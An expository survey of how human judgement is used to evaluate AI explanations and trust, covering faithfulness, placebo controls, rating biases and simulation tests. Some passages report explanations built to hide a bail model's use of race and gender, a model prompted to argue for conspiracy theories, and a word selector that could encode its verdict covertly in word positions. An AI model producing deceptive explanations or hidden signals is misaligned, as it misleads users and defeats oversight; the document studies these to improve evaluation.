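# Human evaluation of AI trustworthiness and interpretability: what it can establish and where it fails

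## What human raters are asked to judge

Human evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) uses people's judgements, or their performance on a task, as evidence about an AI system. It includes questionnaires about how much users trust a chatbot, experiments in which doctors work with and without a diagnostic model, and exercises in which people judge whether an account of a model's behaviour is right. A model is a trained program that turns an input into an output. Modern models do this using millions or billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can simply read the reason for an output off those numbers. Researchers in interpretability, also called explainability, therefore try to provide explanations, meaning anything shown to a person to convey why a model gave an output. An explanation can be a rule, an example, a paragraph of text or a feature attribution, which scores each part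 of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Feature attributions are usually shown as heatmaps, with darker shading for the parts that contributed more.

Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. The model recommends refusing an applicant, and beside the recommendation the loan officer sees a heatmap of the application form, with income in dark red, years at the current address pale, and postcode almost white. A researcher asks whether this is a good explanation, and the officer says yes. That answer could support a claim about comprehension, that the officer understood from the colours that income counted most. It could support a claim about the heatmap's accuracy, that income did drive the score and the postcode did not. Or it could support a claim about the model, that it scores applicants well and fairly enough for the bank to act on its recommendations.

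One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. The officer may read the colours perfectly even though the heatmap is wrong and the model relied on the postcode. The heatmap may also be accurate for a model that performs badly. The same difficulty arises when a chatbot prints a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer. A reader can follow every step without learning whether those steps produced the answer or whether the answer is correct.

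### Raters and participants

People serve in these studies as either raters or participants. A rater judges a system, its output or an explanation, and the researcher uses that judgement as a measurement. A participant performs a task, and the researcher measures their performance. For example, a loan officer who is asked to score a heatmap from 1 to 7 is a rater. The same officer is a participant if the researcher counts how many bad loans they catch with and without the heatmap.

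Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, make almost the same distinction for a legal purpose. US research ethics rules define a human subject as a living individual "about whom" a researcher obtains information, and Kaushik and colleagues separate information about a worker from information that merely comes from one. Crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) who label the parts of speech in a text supply information about the text. By contrast, researchers in one experiment asked two groups to write questions and paid one group 15 cents extra for each question that fooled a model. They compared the two sets of questions to learn how the arrangement changed what the workers did, so the data were about the workers. Whether data count as information about workers can also change after collection. Several teams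 released datasets that crowdworkers had written, and other researchers later used those datasets to train models that guess which worker wrote which text.

Raters introduce errors of their own, which affects how much weight their ratings deserve as evidence. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, treat each rating as the sum of the system's true state, the reviewer's severity, and noise. They analyzed 2,611 recordings of an AI agent conducting real job interviews. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. That was more than the agent's improvement over five months, which was 0.53 standard deviations after adjusting for reviewer severity. The raw scores flattened when the stricter reviewer joined, making it look as if the agent had stopped improving.

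### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the usual way of sorting these studies, which has three levels based on how closely the people and the task resemble real use.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users perform the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of a model, and the researcher measures whether the model's explanations improve the diagnoses, such as by helping doctors catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline by comparing this improvement with how much explanations written by another person would have helped.

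Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation), or say how the input would have to change to change the output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a measurable property as a proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of input features a model uses.

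Each level of evaluation costs less than the one before, but the cheaper levels depend on assumptions. We can draw conclusions about loan officers from the number of features in the bank's model only if earlier experiments have shown that officers cope better with fewer features. Results from an online experiment with invented application forms apply to the bank only if the simplified task keeps what makes the real one hard. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore want the levels to inform one another. They imagine a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Statistical methods could then identify the factors that make one task resemble another. They concede that the table would be expensive, since every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

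The scheme covers the realism of an evaluation in much more detail than what a given answer is evidence of. A doctor on a real ward who is asked which of two explanations is better is still giving an opinion, which may or may not contain information about the model.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on natural language processing (AI that deals with text), Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish the plausibility of an explanation from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) still use these two categories to organize the evaluation of explanations in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*.

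An explanation can easily be plausible or faithful without being both. Suppose a developer attaches a text generator to a model and trains the generator on human-written explanations. The generator learns to imitate those explanations, but nothing in the training ties its text to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, because the judge acts on it with confidence.

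They argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a computation, and the rater does not see the computation. The rater sees only the explanation, the input and the output. (A rater who already understood the model would not need the explanation.) Raters can compare the explanation with their own idea of how a sensible decision-maker would have reached that output, and a closer match makes the explanation more convincing, so a high rating measures plausibility. Researchers cannot solve this by collecting reference explanations from better-informed people, because nobody can write down the correct explanation either.

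The argument is strongest when the model is wrong. If the bank's model refused the applicant because of the postcode, a faithful heatmap must highlight the postcode. The officer, who thinks income should decide, may well prefer a false heatmap that highlights income. Yet people commonly compare explanations with what a knowledgeable person would expect. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. They found that 44% had checked the explanations against expert knowledge, and 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

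Jacovi and Goldberg extend the point from opinions to performance. They imagine a system whose heatmap marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to accept the output when the heatmap looks sensible, and their decisions improve. The heatmap is useful even though everything it conveys about the model's reasoning is false. Better decisions therefore show that the explanation's appearance correlates with the model being right, not that the explanation is faithful.

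When opinions cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model, researchers can sometimes test it by changing the input and checking whether the model responds as the explanation implies. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, did this with models that predict whether mild cognitive impairment will become Alzheimer's disease within three years. Language models turned the feature attributions into prose for clinicians. In practice, expensive tests such as brain scans are often missing, and the predictive model has to compensate, for example by filling in an average value. Kamalov took 307 patients with complete records, hid some of the tests, collected the explanations, and then restored the tests to see what changed. Between 12% and 23% of the attribution went to tests whose results were hidden from the model.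 Even when the instructions named the missing tests, the reports were right only 27% to 41% of the time about whether obtaining one would change the prediction, and a clinician could not have told from the wording which statements were true. Accuracy improved when an added step checked these statements against the predictive model.

The argument goes too far as a general ban on human evidence, though, because it treats knowledge of a model as all or nothing. A researcher can establish one fact about a model, for instance by removing the postcode from its input so that the model can't use it, and then score people's judgments against that fact. Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation among the existing ways to measure how well an explanation reflects a model. Their argument does rule out relying on the judgment of a person who has only the explanation to go on. They also consider perfect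 faithfulness unattainable, since any explanation simplifies and must therefore be wrong on some inputs. They ask for measures of how faithful a method is, and on which models and inputs.

### What only people can show

Measuring a model cannot settle whether people understand it. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, go further and say that interpretability should be judged by users' behaviour rather than the modeller's intuition. In experiments with 3,800 participants, they found that people could best predict the output of a model of apartment prices when it was simple and its workings were visible. In most of the experiments, seeing the workings also made people worse at correcting the model's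 large mistakes. Inspecting the model could not have revealed this, because its predictions were identical in every condition and only the presentation varied.

People can also misread a perfectly faithful explanation. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences with each word shaded to indicate its importance, and asked how important one of the words had been to the model. The shading was random, so the correct answer depended only on the colour. But the 7,500 answers also varied with the word's length, position and emotional charge. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of these distortions, including the effect of word length, with longer texts and a different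 attribution method.

Jacovi and Goldberg adopted a related view within months. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) examines systems in which one component selects words from a text and another makes a decision from those words alone. By the accepted standard, the selected words are a faithful explanation because the deciding component saw nothing else. But the selector could signal its answer through the positions of the words it selects, say by choosing words near the start for "positive" and near the end for "negative", and a reader who attends to the words would miss the signal. To test whether such a signal exists, they trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. For one system, it correctly guessed the verdict on film reviews 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This shows that the definition of faithfulness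 allows a system to use such a signal, but does not prove that this one did.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the same worry about a newer technique, in which one network describes a model's internal state in words and another reconstructs the state from that description. The reconstruction could be perfect even if the text is a code that no human can read. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is usually necessary but never sufficient, because an explanation must also be useful to someone.

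### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines trust as a person's belief that a model will keep to some contract, together with an acceptance of being vulnerable if it does not. Trustworthiness is the model's capacity to keep the contract. The contract has to be explicit, because a bank's model might be trustworthy for predicting default but not for treating applicants equally. On this account, trust also requires that the person have something at stake, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

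Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose the loan officer trusts the system because its interface looks polished. Polish and accuracy may well go together, since a large budget pays for both, but the officer would trust the system just as much if someone made the model worse without changing the interface. That trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. To test whether trust is warranted, researchers can measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure again. Only the part of their trust that changes with the model is evidence of its quality, and a questionnaire given only once cannot separate that part from the rest.

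Reliance is what a person does with a system's advice, and it can differ widely from how much the person says they trust the system. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, 84% of the nearly 50,000 software developers in a 2025 survey used AI tools or planned to, while 33% trusted the accuracy of the results. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, apparently because social barriers kept them from asking the experts.

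Heavy use of a system and agreement with its advice are therefore poor evidence that it is trustworthy. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. Most of the studies record people's decisions both before and after they see the advice. An officer who agrees with a correct recommendation may already have known the answer, and only the earlier decision can show whether the advice made a difference.

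### Ground truth and chance level

To judge whether advice was correct, a researcher needs ground truth, an answer known independently of the person under test. It is easy to find out what the bank's model would output for an application by running the model. It is harder to find out whether the model was right about the applicant, because repayment takes years to observe and refused applicants never get the chance to repay. A question such as "how much do you trust this system?" has no ground truth.

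A score against ground truth means little without the chance level, the score that guessing would produce. When all answers are equally likely, the chance level is one divided by the number of answers, or 50% for two, 25% for four and 5% for twenty. Jacovi and Goldberg's classifier, which saw only the positions of the selected words, scored 11% on a task with twenty categories, more than double the chance level. On a task with three categories, it scored 33.45% for one system, almost exactly the chance level. Kamalov's scores of 27% to 41% were below the 50% that guessing would produce, since the statements had two possible values.

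The baseline for prediction accuracy is higher when a model gives some outputs more often than others. If the bank's model approves 80% of applications, a person who always answers "approve" will predict it correctly 80% of the time without understanding it. It is safer to compare people who saw the explanation with similar people who did not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the utility of an explanation as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it.

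Where ground truth is missing, researchers often report agreement between raters instead, but raters can also agree by chance. Two raters who each approve 90% of explanations at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two raters with the same approval rates agree on 90% of the explanations, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

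Low agreement is a warning sign even when the raters are experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's responses on mental health, and only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. Much of the rest came from the experts' different clinical schools. High agreement doesn't guarantee that ratings are accurate, because raters who share a false idea of how a model works can still agree.

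## Ratings of trust, clarity and satisfaction

A questionnaire is the cheapest way to collect people's judgements of an AI system. Raters mark how strongly they agree with each of a set of statements, usually on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) used statements such as "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion." A single answer is noisy, because one rater may misread the statement and another may avoid the ends of every scale. Researchers therefore write several statements on one subject and average each rater's answers into a score. They then compare the scores of groups that saw different things, or give the same statements before and after use and calculate the change in score.

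Many teams borrow existing scales. A scale from research on technology adoption covers how useful and easy to use people expect a tool to be. The Godspeed scale, from robotics, covers how intelligent a machine seems, and the NASA Task Load Index covers how demanding and frustrating people found a task.

Averaging can hide differences between items. If the loan officer gives a heatmap 5 for clarity and 1 for accuracy, the average is 3, the same as for a colleague who gave it 3 on both. Researchers often check that answers to different items are correlated. A correlation suggests the items have something in common, but that could just be a general liking for the product.

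The officer rating the heatmap is the best authority on whether it seemed clear, whether it was tiring to use, and whether they would want to use it again. A bank that wants to know if its staff will accept a system should ask them, and poor scores are a good reason to redesign the screen even if the model is excellent. But the bank shouldn't treat a high score for "I trust this system" as a fact about the system. Researchers can test this inference by changing something that doesn't affect the system's quality and checking whether the ratings change.

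### Fluency and tone

According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists there found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Users may have noticed the errors and marked the eloquent system down for them, but rated its style highly enough to compensate. Or they may have missed the errors and cared little about style. Ratings of an eloquent system with correct answers and a curt one with wrong answers would distinguish these explanations. Either way, a buyer who saw only the ratings could not tell which system gave correct answers.

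A conversational manner seems to have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on experiments by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which users trusted more conversational chatbots more, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weakening of people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and judgement. Tone can also change behaviour. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that a warm tone made users more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers, even though they had fact-checking tools available.

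Ratings can even favour a system that misleads people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers had instructed the model to argue either for the theory or against it. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than those who heard the case against it, and they reported more trust in AI afterwards.

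People can notice errors, though. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), 419 participants rated the accuracy of texts that were genuine or contained minor or major hallucinations (false statements made up by a model). Their ratings fell as the hallucinations got larger. Being asked about accuracy may have helped, because it gave them a reason to look for mistakes. Raters who are asked about trust or helpfulness may not have that reason.

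Changes in presentation do not always affect the scores. Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, showed people text by humans and by language models in several versions of a user interface. Neither the interface nor the author affected how credible people found the text, although they found the AI text clearer. Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, found no effect on trust from human-like wording or from signs that the chatbot was uncertain. Trust scores correlated with how inclined each rater was to trust AI in general, so they partly measured the rater's disposition.

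### Expectations

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, varied what people were told about a model before they used it. Each of the 162 participants read a landing page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. They then used a model from the same family (OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude), but not necessarily the one on the page. Each family had a weak, a middling and a strong model, and the team paired every model with every description within each family. As a result, 54 people got the model described, 54 got a weaker one (the oversold group) and 54 got a stronger one (the undersold group). Everyone used their model to generate an image, draft a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms.

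Before using the model, when participants had only its description to go on, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group rated it at 4.79. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of the ratings gives an effect size, Cohen's d, of 0.66. On the scale for usefulness and ease of use, d was 0.43. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect.

After three tasks the undersold group had raised its ratings and the oversold group had lowered them, but a gap remained. The paper's main text gives no significance test for that gap, so it is hard to say how much of it is due to chance. Morabito and colleagues describe both groups as updating towards reality, but the landing page's effect may instead have worn off. Their ratings would have converged in much the same way if everyone had ended up with the same lukewarm opinion, regardless of which model they had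 used.

GPT-5 scored the quality of every submission against a rubric. The scores rose with the strength of the real model but not with the strength of the advertised one, and they did not predict how a participant's opinion of the model changed. Morabito and colleagues report standardized coefficients, which show how many standard deviations one measure changes when another changes by one standard deviation. The coefficients for quality were −0.01 and 0.11 on the two scales, neither reliably different from zero. The coefficients were 0.47 and 0.50 for whether the model had met the participant's expectations, and 0.47 and 0.36 for growth in the participant's confidence in working with the model.

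That contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only about 0.30 with those of human judges, who agreed with one another no better, and noise in a predictor pulls its coefficient towards zero. Each participant also gave their opinions on met expectations and changed impressions about the same model in one session, so some correlation between the two is to be expected. The experimental result is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to the pages they read. A false description changed their first ratings but not the quality of their work. Morabito and colleagues recommend that evaluators either hide the model's identity or measure expectations and adjust for them.

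### Misleading explanations

An explanation can raise trust by omitting a fact that should lower it. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that deliberately used race and gender. They then produced explanations that replaced race and gender with correlated features. People familiar with bail decisions were far more willing to trust the model after reading these explanations than after reading explanations of the same model that disclosed its use of race and gender.

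The misleading explanations also matched the model's outputs closely, so they would pass a common test of whether an explanation is accurate. If postcode and income are correlated in the bank's data, a rule about income may predict nearly every decision of a model that actually uses postcode. A loan officer could check the rule against a hundred past applications, find that it fits, and rate it highly.

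### Placebo explanations

Many studies compare people who see an explanation with people who see none. A difference between the groups cannot show that the explanation's content mattered, because the first group also had more to read, saw a more elaborate screen, and perhaps thought the developers had made an effort. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), which used an assistant that teaches chess, objects to such comparisons on the grounds that most explanations will raise users' satisfaction, whether or not they are correct.

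A placebo explanation addresses this problem the way a sugar pill does in a drug trial. It looks like a real explanation but carries no information about the model. For the bank's heatmap, the researcher could keep the form and colours but assign the shading at random. If officers like the random heatmap as much as the real one, their liking doesn't depend on what the real one conveys about the model.

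Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used this control to study performance rather than satisfaction. They recruited 796 people online and showed each ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices. For each pair, participants saw bar charts of the features that supposedly mattered most to each model and had to pick the one that would be more accurate in the real world. To establish the right answer, the researchers trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both in New York, where the Los Angeles model did worse.

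Each participant saw only one kind of explanation. Some saw the weights of ridge or lasso regressions, simple models that people often consider interpretable on their own. Others saw attributions from SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the input features, and the rest saw random numbers in identical charts. Half the groups worked with a dense dataset, in which every feature had a value, and half with a sparse one that had eight extra features. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

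| Explanation | Dense data (% correct) | Sparse data (% correct) | Overall (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (placebo) | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge weights | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso weights | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

On sparse data, people shown SHAP charts scored 19.5 percentage points above guessing. But the placebo group, who saw random charts, also did well, so the content of the SHAP charts accounts for only 9.3 of those points. People shown ridge or lasso weights did worse on sparse data than the placebo group. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with nothing useful to go on ignored their instructions and picked the model with the smaller error on the displayed example. That strategy would have been right for six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten dense ones, which almost exactly matches the placebo group's scores. The researchers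 present this explanation as speculation, but a placebo group is valuable because it captures the effect of shortcuts they did not foresee.

The experiment also shows that findings about a method generalize poorly. Ridge weights gave the best result on dense data and the worst on sparse data. The listing shown affected success more than almost any other factor in the statistical model, while the number of features in the chart had no detectable effect.

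A randomly shaded heatmap is a weak placebo when the outcome is a rating, because raters may reject it for looking silly. It may, for example, put the darkest red on the applicant's phone number. If the real heatmap gets higher ratings than this placebo, that shows only that it looks more plausible. A stricter control would be a plausible heatmap from a different model. If raters cannot tell it from the real one, their approval does not depend on which model the heatmap describes.

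### Ratings of reasoning traces

Bhambri and colleagues compared what people thought of reasoning traces with how useful the traces were for training. Developers often train a small model on traces from a larger one, hoping it will learn to reason the same way. The researchers used questions about overlapping events, such as which other employer a man had while he worked at a certain university. They prepared four kinds of trace. The first came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes at length. GPT-4o-mini wrote the second and third, which were summaries and explanations of the R1 traces. For the fourth, a program filled in a short template with the type of time relation in the question and the fact that answered it.

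One hundred raters, 25 for each kind of trace, each scored five examples. On average across six statements about predictability, comprehensibility, interpretability and faithfulness, they gave the R1 traces about 3.4 out of 5 and the template traces about 4.8. They also found the R1 traces much more frustrating to read (4.58 against 2.42). The order was nearly reversed when the traces were used to train models. R1 traces produced the most accurate model in all but one case, and the template traces produced the least accurate.

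The raters' task had nothing to do with training, so this is less paradoxical than it sounds. Their scores are a good measure of reading effort and a reason not to show customers raw R1 traces, but they don't measure whether a trace helps train a model.

The ratings are no guide to faithfulness either, although two of the six statements are labelled as measuring it. One is about gaps in the reasoning and the other about consistency with the facts in the question, so both concern the text rather than what drove the model. The statement that the reasoning "helped me understand why the model acted or concluded" as it did is closer to faithfulness. It scored 4.86 for the template traces, which did not record any model's reasoning, and 4.53 for the summaries, which a second model had written. Raters were reporting that they felt they understood, and Hase and Bansal, Baer and colleagues, and Buçinca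 and colleagues all found that such reports failed to predict performance.

A clear trace may not even be good evidence that the answer is right. In a separate experiment, Bhambri and colleagues trained small models on traces that were deliberately wrong but always ended in the correct answer. On the questions about overlapping events, one such model answered 64% correctly, compared with 53% for the same model after training on correct traces. A larger model did slightly better with correct traces (82% against 79%), and the results differed between datasets. Still, a model can evidently learn to give right answers after wrong reasoning, so readers should not treat their approval of the reasoning as a check on the answer.

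### Does explainability go with trust?

Developers often justify explanations by saying they make people trust AI. To test this, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* Sixty measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, and the other thirty used methods such as interviews and observation. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.2. Its square, about 4%, is the share of the variation in trust associated with explainability. Atf and Lewis call this correlation moderate in the abstract and weak in the results section. "Weak" is more accurate because their own cutoff for a moderate correlation is 0.3.

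The studies' results also vary more than chance would explain. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, meaning that about 78% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. The average correlation looks precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.22, but that interval doesn't show how widely the underlying correlations vary. The paper estimates their variance at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If they follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. Explanations would then barely affect trust in some settings and affect it a fair amount in others. That is plausible, since the studies range from data governance to interface design and their explanations from interactive dashboards to prose.

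Even a much stronger correlation between having an explanation and trusting the model would not be evidence that the systems deserved trust, because the pooled figure doesn't measure how good they were. Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations would have raised it. An honest explanation can lower it, as when the loan officer learns that the bank's model relies on postcodes and rightly stops trusting it. If half of all models were good and half were bad, and explanations let people tell them apart perfectly, trust would rise for the good models and fall for the bad ones, and the overall correlation could be zero. The correlation would be high if explanations made every model seem equally more trustworthy, whether or not it was good.

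Atf and Lewis advise designers to work on making systems trustworthy rather than on raising users' trust. They describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that displayed their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of how the tool calculated its figures, but the account did little to change their minds. They trusted the tool largely because researchers, rather than a for-profit company, had made it.

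## Tests of whether people can predict a model

Researchers can test a person's claim to understand a model by asking them to predict what it will do. If a loan officer has learned from heatmaps how the bank's model works, the officer should be able to read a new application and say whether the model would approve it. The bank can then run the model to check the officer's answer, which, unlike a rating, can be wrong.

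### How a simulation test works

Besides forward simulation, researchers use counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees an input, the model's output and usually an explanation, then predicts the output for an edited version of the input. The officer might see that the model refused an applicant and predict whether it would still refuse if the applicant earned £5,000 more. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare verbal descriptions of feature attributions with the reasons a language model gives for its own answers.

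*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) set out a procedure that several later teams adapted. In its forward test, participants study 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's outputs but no explanations, then predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then study the same 16 examples with explanations and predict the same new inputs again. The gain is their accuracy in the second round of predictions minus their accuracy in the first. A participant who predicts 20 of 32 outputs correctly before seeing explanations and 24 afterwards has gained 12.5 percentage points.

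The new inputs come without explanations because an explanation can give away the answer. LIME, one of the methods in the study, approximates a model's behaviour near one input with a weighted sum of a few features, and its display includes the predicted output. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case: if an explanation only encoded the model's output, people who saw it during the test would score perfectly and learn nothing about the model. In a counterfactual test, participants can keep the explanation in view because it concerns the original input.

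Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the rounds to the explanations. But by the last round, participants have also studied the examples twice and seen the test inputs before. Colin and colleagues object that these learning effects can bias the results, so they assigned different people to each condition. One group trained with explanations and another without. A third saw placebo heatmaps, which marked visually striking parts of each image but were made without using the model. This design requires many more people because some participants are better at the task than others. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 participants, while Hase and Bansal worked with 32 students.

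### Correcting for guessing

When a model gives one output more often than another, the baseline is the score for always giving the commoner answer. If a model outputs "A" for 70% of inputs and "B" for the rest, a participant who scores 76% has beaten that baseline by only six points. (Guessing "A" at random 70% of the time would score less, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%.)

The correction used in Cohen's kappa rescales accuracy so that someone who only matches the baseline scores 0 and someone who is always right scores 1. An accuracy of 76% with a baseline of 70% gives (0.76 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.20. If the test had contained equal numbers of A and B cases, the baseline would have been 50%, and the same accuracy would have given (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.52. Researchers who cannot balance the test can average a person's accuracy on the A cases with their accuracy on the B cases.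 Someone who always answers "A" gets 100% on the A cases and 0% on the B cases, for an average of 50%.

People can also predict a model by working out the right answer themselves, so balancing the outputs isn't enough. If the bank's model is right about 90% of applicants, an officer who judges applicants very well can predict it about 90% of the time without knowing how it works. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of cases in which the model correctly answered A, wrongly answered A, correctly answered B and wrongly answered B. A person who always gives the true answer then scores 50%.

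Even then, someone who knows nothing about the model may score well above 50%. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests with language models in place of people. The model under study had got half the test cases wrong. The language models saw a description of the task and the names of the classes, but no examples of the model's behaviour, yet on several datasets they predicted more than 70% of its outputs. Predicting every correct output would account for only 50 percentage points, so they must also have predicted at least 40% of the errors. Presumably some inputs mislead almost everyone, just as the officer and the bank's model could both be misled by the same detail on a form. Researchers therefore need to measure how well people predict the model without explanations, rather than assume a chance level.

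A score of 65% on a balanced test does not estimate how often the officer would foresee the model's decisions on an ordinary day, because half the test's cases are errors.

### Which explanations helped

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on two models, one that judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive and one that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. They collected 2,166 predictions of the models' outputs. Without explanations, participants predicted correctly about 63% of the time on the reviews and 71% on the census records. The only clear gains came from LIME, which raised accuracy by 11.25 points on the census records, and from a method that explains an output by showing a similar known case, which raised it by 9.53 points in the counterfactual tests.

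Those two results are weaker than they look. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 2 to 20 points and from about 1 to 18. Hase and Bansal also made twenty comparisons, by grouping the same data once by dataset and once by type of test, and about one in twenty would pass a 5% threshold even if no method worked. The intervals for the other methods are equally wide, so the study doesn't show that those methods are useless either. Some of the edited reviews were also barely coherent, such as "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two."

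The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system gave its output. A combination of four methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly help students predict the system's output. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance that a student predicted correctly. That range rules out a strong link between ratings and correct predictions, but not a modest one.

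Colin and colleagues found larger effects, but not on every task. Their participants trained on 15 images over three sessions and predicted the model's output for seven new images after each session. One model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants predicted its output correctly about 62% of the time on average when they trained without explanations, and about 82% when they trained with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that most supported the output. On a task with leaves from two plant families, the best methods raised accuracy from 75% to 85%. On a task with two species of fox, no method helped, and everyone scored around 60% or below.

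Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model, but not which feature of that part mattered. If the heatmap highlights snow, the feature is obvious. If it highlights a fox's ears, a participant still doesn't know whether the model used their shape, size or colour. In support of this explanation, they found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions looked alike in both classes. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three tasks, which differ in many other ways.

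Usefulness is measured as people's accuracy with explanations divided by their accuracy without them. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 on the husky and wolf task. On the leaf task, even perfect predictions would have scored only about 1.33, because people already did well without explanations. The ratio therefore works for ranking methods on one task but works poorly for comparing tasks.

The placebo heatmaps had little effect. People did slightly worse with them than with no heatmap on two tasks, and slightly better on the leaves task. These small and inconsistent differences hardly support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but they do make it unlikely that Grad-CAM's 20-point gain came from people trying harder because they were shown a heatmap.

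*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could identify a model's output from its explanations, in 19 studies with 950 participants in all. In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird with four heatmaps, one for each of four possible species, and had to pick the species the model had predicted. The task left out the species' names so that people could not use their knowledge of birds. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

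| Explanation | Model was right (% correct) | Model was wrong (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 69.2 | 53.6 |
| BagNet | 50.4 | 30.0 |

BagNet adds up the evidence in each species' heatmap and predicts the species with the highest total. The heatmaps shown to people therefore contained everything needed to predict its output, which was the species whose heatmap had the most red. But people identified that species only half the time when the model was right, and barely more often than by guessing when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues think the heatmaps for the leading species look too similar.

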